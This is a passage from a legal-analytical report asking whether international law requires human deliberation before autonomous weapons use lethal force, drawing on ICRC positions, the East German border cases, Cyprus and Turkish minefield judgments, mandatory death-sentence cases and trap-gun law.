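# Must a human deliberate before lethal force is used? Human judgement as a legal safeguard in autonomous weapons

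## The question, the weapons and the law that applies

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and since 2013 governments have been discussing what limits the law sets on newer kinds. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) identify how much human involvement the law requires, and of what kind, as one of the main disputes in those talks. A narrower question is whether a person must deliberate before each use of lethal force, that is, weigh the reasons for and against it with the power to decide either way. The alternative is that the law requires only that the facts justify the force, whatever triggers it.

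Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a bounded stretch of countryside for thirty minutes and strike any tank that matches its target profile. A target profile is the set of sensor conditions that makes a weapon treat something as a target. The commander has good reason to expect enemy tanks in the area but does not know how many or where they are. In the 22nd minute, the sensors register a match and the drone strikes a tank that nobody has looked at.

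A second case is a sentry gun that fires at any person who crosses a line on the ground. A man crosses at night and the gun kills him. He may have been an enemy raider, a deserter with his hands up, or a farmer. If he was a raider, the facts may well have justified killing him, but nobody had judged that they did. This case is harder than the tank because a person's legal status can change from one moment to the next, while a tank's rarely changes.

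### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No international agreement defines these weapons, but the working definitions have nearly the same core. The fullest account of the mechanism is in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight, sound or some other signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match the target profile. That person does not pick the particular target and probably will not know what will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. A later paper, ICRC (2026), goes further and states that the user *cannot* determine these things in advance. That is slightly too strong for the drone, since a commander might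 know that the area holds exactly one tank, but it fits the sentry gun well.

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines, the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit) as autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) adds the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars. It also describes a newer loitering munition, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly use AI to find, choose and strike a target with no operator involved. A missile that steers itself to a tank is not autonomous in this sense if a gunner chose the tank.

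The United States distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous only if it attacks individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. The drone in the example searches for a type of target, so it is autonomous. It might not be if it were sent after a formation that a scout had just reported.

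That line is hard to draw when targets move. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The 2023 definitions do not settle whether the drones may then search the area for the tanks one by one, and the original human choice arguably no longer covers such a search. President Trump has since ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

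The sentry gun raises the opposite difficulty, since it may be too simple to qualify as an autonomous weapon. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) sorts weapons into inert, automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous, and classes a tripwire sentry gun as automated. On Crootof's account, the gun does not "select" a target but responds predictably to a preset trigger. The ICRC's definition covers mines and would also cover the gun, whereas the Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. The classification matters a good deal for drafting a treaty but very little for the question of deliberation, because under every one of these schemes nobody is thinking about the person being shot at when the gun fires.

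### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the particular target or target group. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

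Just Security roughly matches "human in the loop" to the Pentagon directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "human on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A supervised weapon is still autonomous because a strike goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it.

Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop often depends on how people choose to use a weapon rather than on the machine itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop.

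Most current uses of autonomous weapons are more restricted than either running example. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use these weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. The drone and the sentry gun imagined here have no supervisor.

### Three moments of decision

People can make decisions about an autonomous weapon at three moments: when they write the target profile, when they launch the weapon or switch it on, and when it releases force. The claim that "a human decided" may be true for only some of these moments.

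| | Profile written | Weapon launched | Force released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, human in the loop | Designers describe a type of tank | Commander chooses the area and the time | Operator approves this tank |
| Drone, human out of the loop | Designers describe a type of tank | Commander chooses the area and the time | Nobody decides |
| Sentry gun | Designers settle on "any person who crosses" | Soldiers choose the line and switch on the gun | Nobody decides |

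The people involved can know different things at each point. The designers know what the tank looks like to a sensor but nothing about the battle. The commander knows about the battle, including the weather, the scouts' reports and whether refugees are on the road, but does not know about this particular tank. By minute 22, its crew may have climbed out to surrender, or a family may be sheltering behind it. Such facts could matter a great deal, but no one who could stop the strike knows them.

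Boulanin and colleagues consider this gap in time one of the distinguishing features of autonomous weapons. Because the surroundings help trigger the force, a person can commit to using it further ahead than with older weapons, based on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike. The gap is at most thirty minutes for the drone but could be months for a sentry gun.

The ICRC objects to saying that machines make decisions, arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon. That is true, but "a human decided" then applies to practically every autonomous weapon, including the worst, so the phrase cannot distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

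In the ICRC's view, each strike on a particular person or object is an attack that began when a human activated the weapon. The commander must therefore be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time in the thirty minutes, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ on when an attack begins. The alternative is that it begins only when something triggers the weapon. The ICRC gives two reasons for its own reading. First, a treaty on mines already ties several rules to the moment when someone lays the mine. Second, the law requires humans to make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation. The second reason is of limited help in the present dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the law requires a human assessment,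 and of what.

### Humanitarian law

Humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. It applies when states fight each other, and when fighting within a country involves organised armed groups and is serious enough to count as a war. It binds every side, whoever started the fighting. The main treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and many of their rules also bind states as custom. Three of these rules govern almost every attack.

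Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or at fighters who have surrendered or can no longer defend themselves. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids attacks that the attackers should expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

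Distinction is fairly easy to satisfy when the target is a tank. The ICRC classes a tank as a military objective "by nature", so its legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. By contrast, a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed for a day is a lawful target only while they are using it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article that defends the legality of many autonomous weapons, likewise treats recognising tanks as a simple matter of telling objects apart.

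The article and the ICRC disagree about foreseeable mistakes. Suppose there are civilian construction vehicles in the search area, heavy enough to match the target profile. The article argues that the launch might still be lawful if destroying the tanks is militarily vital, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the gain. The ICRC holds that activating a weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack, and so forbidden, whenever one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The article in effect treats the foreseeable error as a risk to weigh, while the ICRC takes it to show that the attacker was not aiming at a specific military target. Under both positions, someone has to find out about the construction vehicles before the launch.

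The disagreement is deeper when the targets are people. A soldier can go from being a lawful target to being a protected person in seconds, and the ICRC doubts that any general profile could account for such changes. To a sensor, a man laying down his rifle to surrender may look much like a man about to shoulder it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law protects those who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so the attacker need not detect unexpressed intentions, and that machines can already recognise the standard gestures. It also points out that the law does not expect a pilot to notice a wounded man whom an infantryman in the trench would see.

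The reply is somewhat persuasive against a general claim that no machine could comply, but it doesn't defend this sentry gun. The gun's target profile has only one condition, crossing the line, so it would fire on a person with raised hands as readily as on one raising a rifle. The ICRC says that using such weapons may also breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

### Human rights law

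Human rights law governs policing and protects the right to life in peacetime and, in part, in war. Its central rule, in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, is that nobody may be arbitrarily deprived of life. A police officer may therefore shoot to kill only when the threat that a particular person poses at that moment leaves no other way to protect life.

Humanitarian law is more permissive than human rights law. It allows armies to attack enemy soldiers because of their status rather than their conduct (status-based targeting). Both bodies of law apply during war. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that humanitarian law determines whether a killing during hostilities is arbitrary.

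The same sentry gun can fall under different rules depending on where it stands. On a front line between two armies, the first question is whether the man who crossed was a fighter. On a border fence in peacetime, or around a prison, even a proven smuggler or an escaping convict would be a lawful target only if he was endangering someone's life, and crossing a line is very weak evidence of that. The drone that hunts tanks is used in war and rarely raises this problem.

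### Outcomes, legal duty and responsibility

Arguments for human deliberation tend to conflate three claims, even though one could be true without the others. The first is that attacks go better, with fewer wrongful deaths, when a person has thought about each of them. The second is that the law requires a person to think, whether or not the thinking improves the result. The third is that unless someone deliberated, there may be nobody to hold to account when an attack goes wrong.

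Suppose tests showed that the drone hit civilian vehicles half as often as human crews did. That would be strong evidence about outcomes, but it would not affect any legal duty to deliberate, since a person can breach such a duty and still get a good result. An investigator also could not use it to determine who should be held responsible for the strikes that went wrong.

Boulanin and colleagues found that governments and experts disagree about whether humanitarian law regulates only the effects of an attack. Some think it does, so an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. Others think the law also requires human beings to evaluate and judge. They concluded that the law gives no general answer on the type and degree of human involvement it requires, and they treated the ability to trace a weapon's effects back to particular people as a separate condition.

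The ICRC firmly favours human judgement, and some treaty text supports its position. The First Additional Protocol addresses certain precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines do not plan or decide in the relevant sense, so the words presuppose people. But a person may plan an attack hours before it happens and from miles away. The text is therefore good evidence that a human must judge at some stage, but much weaker evidence that a human must judge each target at the moment of release.

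This report is about outcomes and legal duty. It covers responsibility only where the review of a killing depends on it, for example when a court has to establish what the person who used force believed.

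## Lethal decisions made for a whole category of people

A categorical decision is a decision, made before the individual case arises, to use force against everyone or everything that fits a description. Examples are an order to shoot anyone who crosses a line and a statute that requires a death sentence for every murderer. The decision must also bind whoever carries it out. If a sergeant tells the guards that people who cross are usually raiders but leaves them free to hold their fire, the guards have only a rule of thumb, because each can still consider whether a particular person is an exception.

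Categorical decisions are different from automated ones. A guard who shoots everyone who crosses because his orders leave him no choice applies a category almost as mechanically as a tripwire does. A machine, meanwhile, could in principle detect facts about one particular man, such as his raised hands, and hold its fire. It would still partly be applying a longer description that its designers also wrote in advance. Each extra condition brings the category closer to an individual assessment, but only for circumstances the designers foresaw. An individual assessment can also take in a fact that nobody listed, for instance that the man is carrying a wounded child. People can do this when their orders allow it, and perhaps an advanced machine could too, but the sentry gun with its single condition cannot.

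The most useful cases are therefore those in which a human being was present at the killing but had no freedom to weigh it.

### The East German border

Between 1949 and 1961, about two and a half million people left the German Democratic Republic (GDR, or East Germany) for West Germany. The GDR built the Berlin Wall in August 1961 to stop them, and fortified the rest of the border with mines and "automatic-fire systems". These systems were fragmentation mines that hung on the fence and went off when somebody disturbed a tripwire, not robotic guns as the name suggests (Brehm, 2017, *Defending the Boundary*). Armed guards also patrolled the border. German prosecutors put the death toll at 264, while one working party counted 938.

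The leading judgment on these deaths is *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court recorded that the guards had orders to allow no crossings, to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them, and to protect the border at all costs. Guards on duty could expect an investigation by the military prosecutor if someone got across, and praise if they shot someone. In December 1984 two guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, aged 20, in the back as he climbed the Wall with a ladder. He bled to death in the two hours before he reached a hospital. The guards' superiors congratulated them and regretted only that they had used so much ammunition.

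After reunification, German courts convicted three of this system's leaders. Heinz Kessler had been minister of defence, Fritz Streletz his deputy, and Egon Krenz the last leader of the ruling party. Kessler's case concerned seven deaths, and Streletz's concerned six of the same deaths. Mines killed five of the seven victims, and guards shot the other two. The three men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany was punishing them for acts that had been lawful when they committed them.

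The Court disagreed. It objected to the devices because their effect was "automatic and indiscriminate", and to the guards' orders because of their "categorical nature". It held that both flagrantly infringed rights in the GDR's own constitution. The practice also breached the GDR's treaty obligations to respect the right to life and the freedom to leave one's country.

The judges thus condemned the orders along with the devices, even though the guards could see the people they were shooting at. The GDR stopped using the mines and automatic-fire systems in about 1984, but the orders stayed the same until the Wall fell in November 1989. A guard shot and killed Chris Gueffroy, aged 20, in February 1989. On this evidence, having a person pull the trigger does not make a categorical order lawful if that person is only allowed to carry it out.

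There is some dispute about how categorical the orders were. Klaus-Dieter Baumgarten, who commanded the border troops from 1979, took his own conviction to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee's *Klaus Dieter Baumgarten v. Germany* (2003) reproduces extracts from his annual orders, which called for training in how to arrest people without firearms, and for "uncompromising" use of firearms only after other means had failed. The border law of 1982 described shooting as the most extreme measure, normally required a warning, and forbade firing at anyone who looked like a child. Baumgarten argued that his soldiers had to save life whenever possible and always aimed at the feet. Germany answered that orders in practice had left no room to consider whether using firearms was proportionate.

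Germany probably had the stronger argument in this exchange. The Berlin court that tried Streletz and Kessler found that practice deliberately went beyond the written rules, and that the guards went by what training and political instruction had taught them. Rules can therefore appear to leave room for discretion even when the decision has in practice been made for a whole category of people. Asking what would have happened to a guard who let someone go is a better test than reading the rules.

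No such argument was available for the mines, because no statute regulated them and a mine cannot fire a warning shot or detect that it is about to kill a child. Baumgarten argued instead that the mines lay in military exclusion zones, behind high fences and clear signs, and that nobody forced anyone to enter. The Committee upheld his conviction. Brehm notes that manufacturers and commentators now defend automatic sentry guns in much the same way.

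On the day it ruled against the leaders, the European Court of Human Rights also rejected the complaint of a former border guard, K.-H. W. The majority reasoned that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that flagrantly violated human rights, which comes close to requiring the guard to judge for himself. This ruling was more controversial than the one against the leaders. Judge Pellonpää (2001), who had voted with the majority against the men who gave the orders, dissented in *K.-H. W. v. Germany*, joined by Judge Zupančič.

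### Did the purpose of the border decide the cases?

Another reading of these judgments is that deliberation hardly mattered. The GDR was killing people to keep its population in. The European Court of Human Rights stressed that ordinary citizens could almost never leave legally, and that a general measure to stop nearly everyone from leaving could not be necessary for the state's security. It found that the deaths served none of the only purposes for which the Convention tolerates lethal force, which are protecting people from violence, making a lawful arrest and quelling a riot. A guard who had deliberated for an hour before shooting Gueffroy would still have violated his right to life.

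*Baumgarten* fits this reading even better. The UN Human Rights Committee relied on the fact that the state used lethal force against people who were nonviolently trying to exercise their right to leave. It recalled that such force is permissible only against a proportionate threat. Its reasoning contains nothing about automatic devices or guards who could not think. Both bodies were formally deciding whether Germany had punished people retroactively, so neither had to lay down a general rule about states' use of lethal force.

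Still, the Strasbourg judges used the words "automatic" and "categorical", which they would not have needed if the purpose alone had settled the matter. Brehm reads them as objecting to the categorical practice as a whole, of which the devices were one part. That seems a fair reading, but it supports a limited conclusion. A categorical order to kill is unlawful in peacetime at least because it will apply to people who threaten no one. The East German cases leave open whether an order would also be unlawful if it applied only to dangerous attackers.

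### Minefields with a lawful purpose

A better test would be a case in which the state had a respectable aim but used a weapon that no one controlled when it went off. Two cases about Turkish minefields fit that description. In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey*, which the European Court of Human Rights summarised in its *Information Note No. 92* (2006), the authorities had mined land near a village to protect a gendarmerie post. They put up two rows of waist-high barbed wire, with warning signs every twenty metres, and warned the villagers in writing and orally. Erkan Erol, aged nine, followed some stray sheep through the wire and lost a leg.

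The Court unanimously found a violation of the right to life because the army's precautions were inadequate. The army had mined pasture where it knew that children grazed animals, and the rows of wire were too far apart to keep a child out. The Court did not base the violation on a mine having taken the place of a human decision. As Brehm observes, the judges did not question the aim of protecting the post, which suggests that human rights law does not exclude automated killing zones altogether.

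Ten years later, in *Sarıhan v. Turkey*, the Court was more lenient still. A twelve-year-old shepherd was severely injured in another fenced and marked minefield, 150 metres from his village. Two soldiers manned a watch post but could not see the whole field. The judges found, by five votes to two, that there was no violation, reasoning that a boy of twelve could understand the danger and that complete protection is impossible because human conduct is unpredictable. Strasbourg Observers' *Trivializing anti-personnel mines and ignoring childness* (2017) is scathing about the judgment, with some reason, since another child was badly hurt in the same field three years after the accident.

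These two cases pose a difficulty for the view that the law already requires a person to deliberate before each use of force, because the judges did not object in either case that nobody had assessed the boy. But the cases do not prove that the law lacks such a requirement. The Court treated the mines as a hazard from which the state had to protect bystanders, and did not have to decide whether a mine could lawfully kill the sort of intruder it was meant for. Brehm concludes from *Erol* that if a weapon will strike anyone who enters an area, the state must effectively keep out everyone whom it may not lawfully kill, a standard that few states could meet for long.

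### The Cyprus buffer zone

Since 1974 a UN-supervised buffer zone has separated the Greek-Cypriot and Turkish-Cypriot parts of Cyprus. Soldiers have shot and killed several people there after they crossed a line, and these cases show what the law expects when a person pulls the trigger.

*Kakoulli v. Turkey*, a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, contains a guard's account of a shooting in October 1996. He saw a man in the distance on the northern side of the line and walked to within about six metres of him. When the man spoke Greek, the guard aimed at him and told him to stop. The man turned and walked towards the border fence, 200 metres away. The guard fired into the air, then into the ground, then roughly at the man's legs. He then fired two more rounds, and the man, Petros Kakoulli, died. The guard explained that he could not have caught Kakoulli before he crossed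 back.

Local police closed the file. An inspector called the killing justified because the guard had given warnings, Kakoulli had not stopped, and the guard had done what his duty required. This was categorical reasoning, although no automated system was involved. It did not follow the guard post's standing orders very closely, since they provided for firing at enemy personnel who kept approaching after a warning. Kakoulli was in civilian dress and walking away. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life.

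By his own account, though, the guard had deliberated. He identified the man, tried lesser measures and escalated step by step. His mistake was to ask whether the man would get away, when the legal test is whether the man was about to kill or seriously injure someone. Deliberating before each shot is therefore not *sufficient* to make a killing lawful.

Three related cases before the European Court of Human Rights support the same conclusion. In *Kallis and Androulla Panayi v. Turkey*, the parents said their son was a nineteen-year-old soldier, off duty and unarmed, who had entered the zone hoping to swap hats with a soldier from the other side. The man killed in *Solomou and Others v. Turkey* (2008) was a demonstrator who had crossed the ceasefire line and begun to climb a flagpole. The applicant in *Andreou v. Turkey* was standing unarmed outside the zone when a bullet hit her in the abdomen,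 and the Court found the force excessive.

Brehm concludes from the Cyprus judgments that the authorities must assess the individual case even when someone is in a forbidden zone, has ignored a warning, may be carrying a weapon, or wears an enemy uniform. A sentry gun's designers might well choose these facts for its target profile.

### Brehm's duty to individuate

Brehm draws from these cases a general duty to *individuate* force, meaning to justify it by reference to the particular person and circumstances. Brehm argues that because everyone has a right to life, including people who are not innocent, the state may not kill violent criminals as a class. A machine that could distinguish violent criminals from harmless trespassers without error would therefore not be good enough. Whoever uses lethal force must reasonably believe that the particular person poses an imminent threat of death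 or serious injury. This requirement applies even if the person will otherwise escape.

Brehm also adds a requirement about the process, based on *Kakoulli*, in which the Court expected people who use force to remain able to assess all the relevant circumstances and to organise their actions to minimise the risk to life. Drawing on Lieblich and Benvenisti, who object to fixing targeting decisions in advance, Brehm argues that a weapon that has factored the victim into a plan beforehand cannot meet this expectation. Brehm concludes that outside combat a human must be constantly and personally engaged in every use of force.

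The first part of the argument is well supported. The claim that humans must be constantly engaged is weaker, because a defender of autonomous weapons could reply that a machine might also check for an imminent threat and adjust its actions. Brehm could answer that the legal test refers to a reasonable *belief*, which needs someone to hold it. The strength of that answer depends on how courts apply tests of belief.

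Brehm also makes a point that doesn't depend on deliberation. Guards may often shoot because their own lives are in danger. If a machine replaces them, that danger disappears, and so does a main justification for killing. This counts against the sentry gun on a peacetime border, however sophisticated its software is, unless the intruder is threatening somebody else.

The duty does not always require a human to fire the weapon. Brehm does not rule out an example from Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial killings. Police have identified a hostage-taker who shows himself for only a split second, too briefly for a human sniper, so a system with facial recognition fires when he appears. People have already judged that this man may be killed, and they supervise throughout, so the system determines only when to fire. In terms of the three moments of decision, an individual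 assessment at launch can suffice if it concerns a known person and little can change before the shot.

### Mandatory death sentences

Courts have considered categorical killing most carefully in capital punishment cases. A judge who must impose a mandatory death sentence is like the East German guard in at least one respect. The judge is present and sees the person, but may not take those observations into account.

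In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered a state law that imposed death for every first-degree murder. James Woodson had sat in a car as a lookout while others robbed a shop and one of them killed the cashier. The Court struck down the sentence by five votes to four. In the leading opinion, three justices objected that the law treated convicted people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They held that the sentencer must be able to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. They also noted that juries under earlier mandatory laws had often refused to convict when they thought death too harsh, and so had still exercised discretion, though not openly.

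*Reyes v. The Queen* (2002) came from Belize, where the law required the death penalty for murder by shooting. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that an offender must have the chance to persuade a court that the death penalty would be disproportionate in his case. It said that refusing him this chance denied his "basic humanity".

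*Thompson v. St Vincent and the Grenadines* (2000) has the closest link to autonomous weapons, because the UN Human Rights Committee decided it under the same article of the Covenant that governs killings by police. A court had convicted Eversley Thompson of murdering a four-year-old girl, and the death sentence was automatic. The Committee found, with some members dissenting, that a state deprives a person of life arbitrarily if it imposes death based solely on the category of crime, without considering the defendant's circumstances or those of the offence.

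In both *Reyes* and *Thompson*, the condemned man could ask the executive for mercy, but neither body thought this an adequate substitute for weighing his case as part of the decision to impose death. A similar argument might apply to a supervisor who can abort an autonomous weapon's attack but has no part in choosing whom it attacks. The comparison is loose, since that supervisor may at least be watching events as they happen.

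These are the strongest authorities for the view that a person must weigh each killing, and they go further than the border cases. Woodson, Reyes and Thompson had each been tried and individually found guilty. That was still not enough to justify their death sentences, because the sentences followed automatically from conviction.

### Why war permits killing by status

The comparison with punishment is much weaker on the battlefield. A death sentence expresses a judgement about what someone deserves, so the court has to hear about the person. Killing an enemy soldier expresses no such judgement. He may be a reluctant conscript and a better man than the one who shoots him, but this is legally irrelevant. A judge also has months to reflect and faces a prisoner who is no danger to the court, while a soldier may have to decide quickly and under threat.

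Humanitarian law can therefore allow status-based targeting. The usual rationale is that combatants have a right to take part in the fighting, and the enemy may not punish them for lawful acts of war. In exchange, they are open to attack whether they are advancing or sleeping. Each of them contributes to the enemy's military strength, which a state at war may try to weaken. The rule is also practical, because attackers can recognise a uniform from a distance and a clear definition of who is a combatant protects everyone who is not.

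This permission applies only to the conduct of hostilities. Once a state has people in its power, the law again requires it to treat them as individuals, even in wartime. Under the Third Geneva Convention, using weapons against prisoners of war, especially escaping ones, is an extreme measure that must always be preceded by appropriate warnings. Camps have sometimes marked a "death line" that prisoners may not cross. According to the standard commentary of 1960, which Brehm quotes, even when a prisoner crosses it, "[f]ire may not be opened automatically". The rule was presumably written for guards who might fire by reflex, but it would apply at least as strongly to an automated gun.

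So the parallel with mandatory sentences is close for prisoners but weak for soldiers in combat. Brehm adds that somebody has to notice which situation applies, for example on a ceasefire line where two states are technically at war but have not fought for decades.

### Where individual assessment returns

Even in combat, a person's status as a combatant does not always make him a lawful target. *Targeting People*, a 2019 note that Brehm wrote for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, sets out the exceptions. A combatant is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") if he is in the enemy's power, if unconsciousness, shipwreck, wounds or sickness have left him defenceless, or if he has clearly shown that he intends to surrender. Attackers must then spare him, even though his uniform and rank have not changed.

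One may object that armies have always used weapons that cannot detect a surrender. A shell in flight will kill a man who has just raised his hands, and no one thinks artillery unlawful for that reason. *Target Profiles*, a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, suggests a reply. With guns, shells and ordinary bombs, a commander applies force to a particular place and time, having judged that a target is there. With sensor weapons, the commander applies force to a kind of target without knowing where or when it will appear. The artillery officer has made a judgement about these particular men, even if it is slightly out of date, whereas the people who set up the sentry gun have made none about the man who crosses. The difference is real, but it shrinks when an army shells an area for hours on old information.

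The law also requires an attacker who cannot tell whether a person is a civilian to presume that he is. Some defenders of autonomous weapons, including Schmitt and Thurnher, whom Brehm discusses, propose algorithms that measure doubt and hold fire when it exceeds a set threshold. This could make a machine more cautious than a frightened soldier, but people would still have to set the threshold before they know what else is happening around the target.

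Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but states and lawyers disagree about when a civilian is doing so and how much evidence an attacker needs. Members of a non-state armed group who have a continuous combat role can lawfully be attacked in much the same way as soldiers, but they often wear no uniform. The advocacy group Article 36 doubts that a sensor could reliably identify any of these people. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard against thieves, so a rifle does not prove that its owner is a fighter. Data on his clothes, gestures, height and location would not prove it either, even when combined with the rifle.

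Lawyers also disagree about whether soldiers must capture an enemy combatant when they safely could. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, written mainly by the lawyer Nils Melzer, holds that an attacker may use no more force than is necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. One of its examples is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who is passing targeting information to an air force by phone. If the other side controls the area and can arrest him without extra risk, it should not kill him. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, replied that no treaty contains such a duty and that the guidance improperly brought police rules into war. In 2013 Ryan Goodman defended a narrower duty, under which soldiers may not kill an enemy whom they could plainly take prisoner without added danger. Michael Schmitt answered that the law protects an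 enemy fighter only once he is *hors de combat*. Article 36 lists the controversy as unresolved.

If Melzer or Goodman is right, then even when the target is a lawful combatant, the attacker has to consider whether that individual could be taken alive. The practical effect on autonomous weapons may be small, because neither a drone far behind enemy lines nor the people who sent it can capture anyone. The duty would matter more for the sentry gun, when a commander decides whether to post one where a patrol could make arrests instead.

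### Tanks and human shapes

The target profile shows why tanks and people pose different problems. Article 36 compares the things that match a profile with the things the user wants to hit, and the two groups are never identical. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above about 10 kilograms. Its users intend it for enemy soldiers, but Erkan Erol and his sheep also matched the profile. A typical anti-vehicle mine needs more than about 150 kilograms, which excludes most people on foot but not a farmer's truck. This mismatch does more damage the longer a weapon stays active, because more things come along that its users didn't intend to hit.

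Designers can make the gap fairly small for tanks, which have a distinctive shape and heat signature and which few civilians own. Brehm accepts that an autonomous weapon may arguably treat objects that look like enemy tanks as lawful targets if it operates within tight limits of space and time. That presumption weakens as the limits widen. States have considered and rejected a purely categorical approach to objects. In 1956 the Red Cross drafted rules that provided for lists of legitimate targets, but the negotiators of the 1970s preferred a definition based on what an object contributes to military action and what destroying it would gain "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

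A tank-hunting drone usually kills the crew. However, the tank is good evidence that its occupants are combatants who are still fighting, whereas a human outline is almost no evidence of a person's status. Adding a uniform or a weapon to the target profile would help identify soldiers, but it would not show which of them had just become *hors de combat*.

A possible remedy is to specify what the weapon must not hit, such as anything near a red cross or red crescent. Moyes objects that this reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian until there is evidence to the contrary, because the weapon in effect protects only those who display a sign it can recognize. The objection is strongest when the sign is the only protection. Adding exceptions to a target profile that is already narrow and accurate seems a clear improvement.

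Human operators also rely on crude categories. In what critics call signature strikes, American drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because their behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. People took part before and during each strike. Article 36 reports criticism that the patterns did not match the legal definition of a target and put civilian men of "military age" at particular risk. Unlike the guards at the Wall, the operators had a screen, some time and the power to refuse, but they may still have based much of their decision on the category.

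Proponents of sentry guns often prefer to change the surroundings rather than the target profile: clear an area of civilians, fence it, and treat anyone who appears there as hostile. Their favourite example is the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy," an engineer at Samsung, which developed one such gun, said in 2007. Yet Brehm notes that North Korean defectors have crossed the zone, including a soldier who walked over in June 2015, as has at least one South Korean civilian. Fencing makes such cases rarer, but Brehm argues in the Article 36 note that it also shifts the burden of proof. A person inside the zone has to show that he is not a target, although the law requires the attacker to establish that he is. A defector could try to show this to a soldier by shouting or raising his hands, but neither would affect a gun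 that responds only to the crossing of the line.

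## Trap guns and the shooter who did not know he was justified

Suppose the man the sentry gun killed had been on his way to murder the guards in their sleep. A guard who knew that could lawfully have shot him, but the gun fired only because he crossed the line. Can the facts justify a killing if nobody considered them? Domestic courts faced this question long before autonomous weapons, because owners used to protect woods, sheds and shops with trap guns. A trap gun, or spring gun, is a loaded firearm that goes off when somebody moves a door or a wire.

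### What an owner may do through a device

In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), English judges refused compensation to a trespasser who had accidentally stepped on the wire of a spring gun, because he knew the wood had such guns. The decision caused an outcry, and Parliament overturned it in 1827. According to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the statute made it a misdemeanour to set a spring gun with intent to inflict grievous bodily injury. It exempted guns that protected a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

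American courts also considered the intruder's intentions. In *United States v. Gilliam*, a nineteenth-century murder case in the District of Columbia Criminal Court, the accused had set a spring gun that shot a man at night. He wanted to call evidence that the dead man was a common thief, to show that the man had come to commit a felony. The court allowed the evidence, although it also held that a gun left without notice in an open field or an outhouse could not justify a killing. The accused had not been there to assess the intruder, so the dead man's intentions could help the defence only if facts that nobody had weighed when the gun fired could make a killing lawful.

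Section 85 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law from 1965, turns this idea into a rule. A person who sets a deadly device is not liable to an intruder if the intrusion was "in fact" one that he could have met with deadly force "were he present". The owner therefore owes nothing if the gun hits a man who has come to murder the family, but he has to pay if it hits a petty thief. The Supreme Court of California explained that "were he present" means that people may do indirectly what they may do directly.

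A householder who shoots in person is usually protected if he makes a reasonable mistake, such as taking a burglar's torch for a pistol. Under the official comment on section 85, the owner of a trap gun has no such protection and escapes liability only if the intruder really was dangerous or had come to commit one of certain serious crimes. The owner therefore bears the risk of the device's mistakes.

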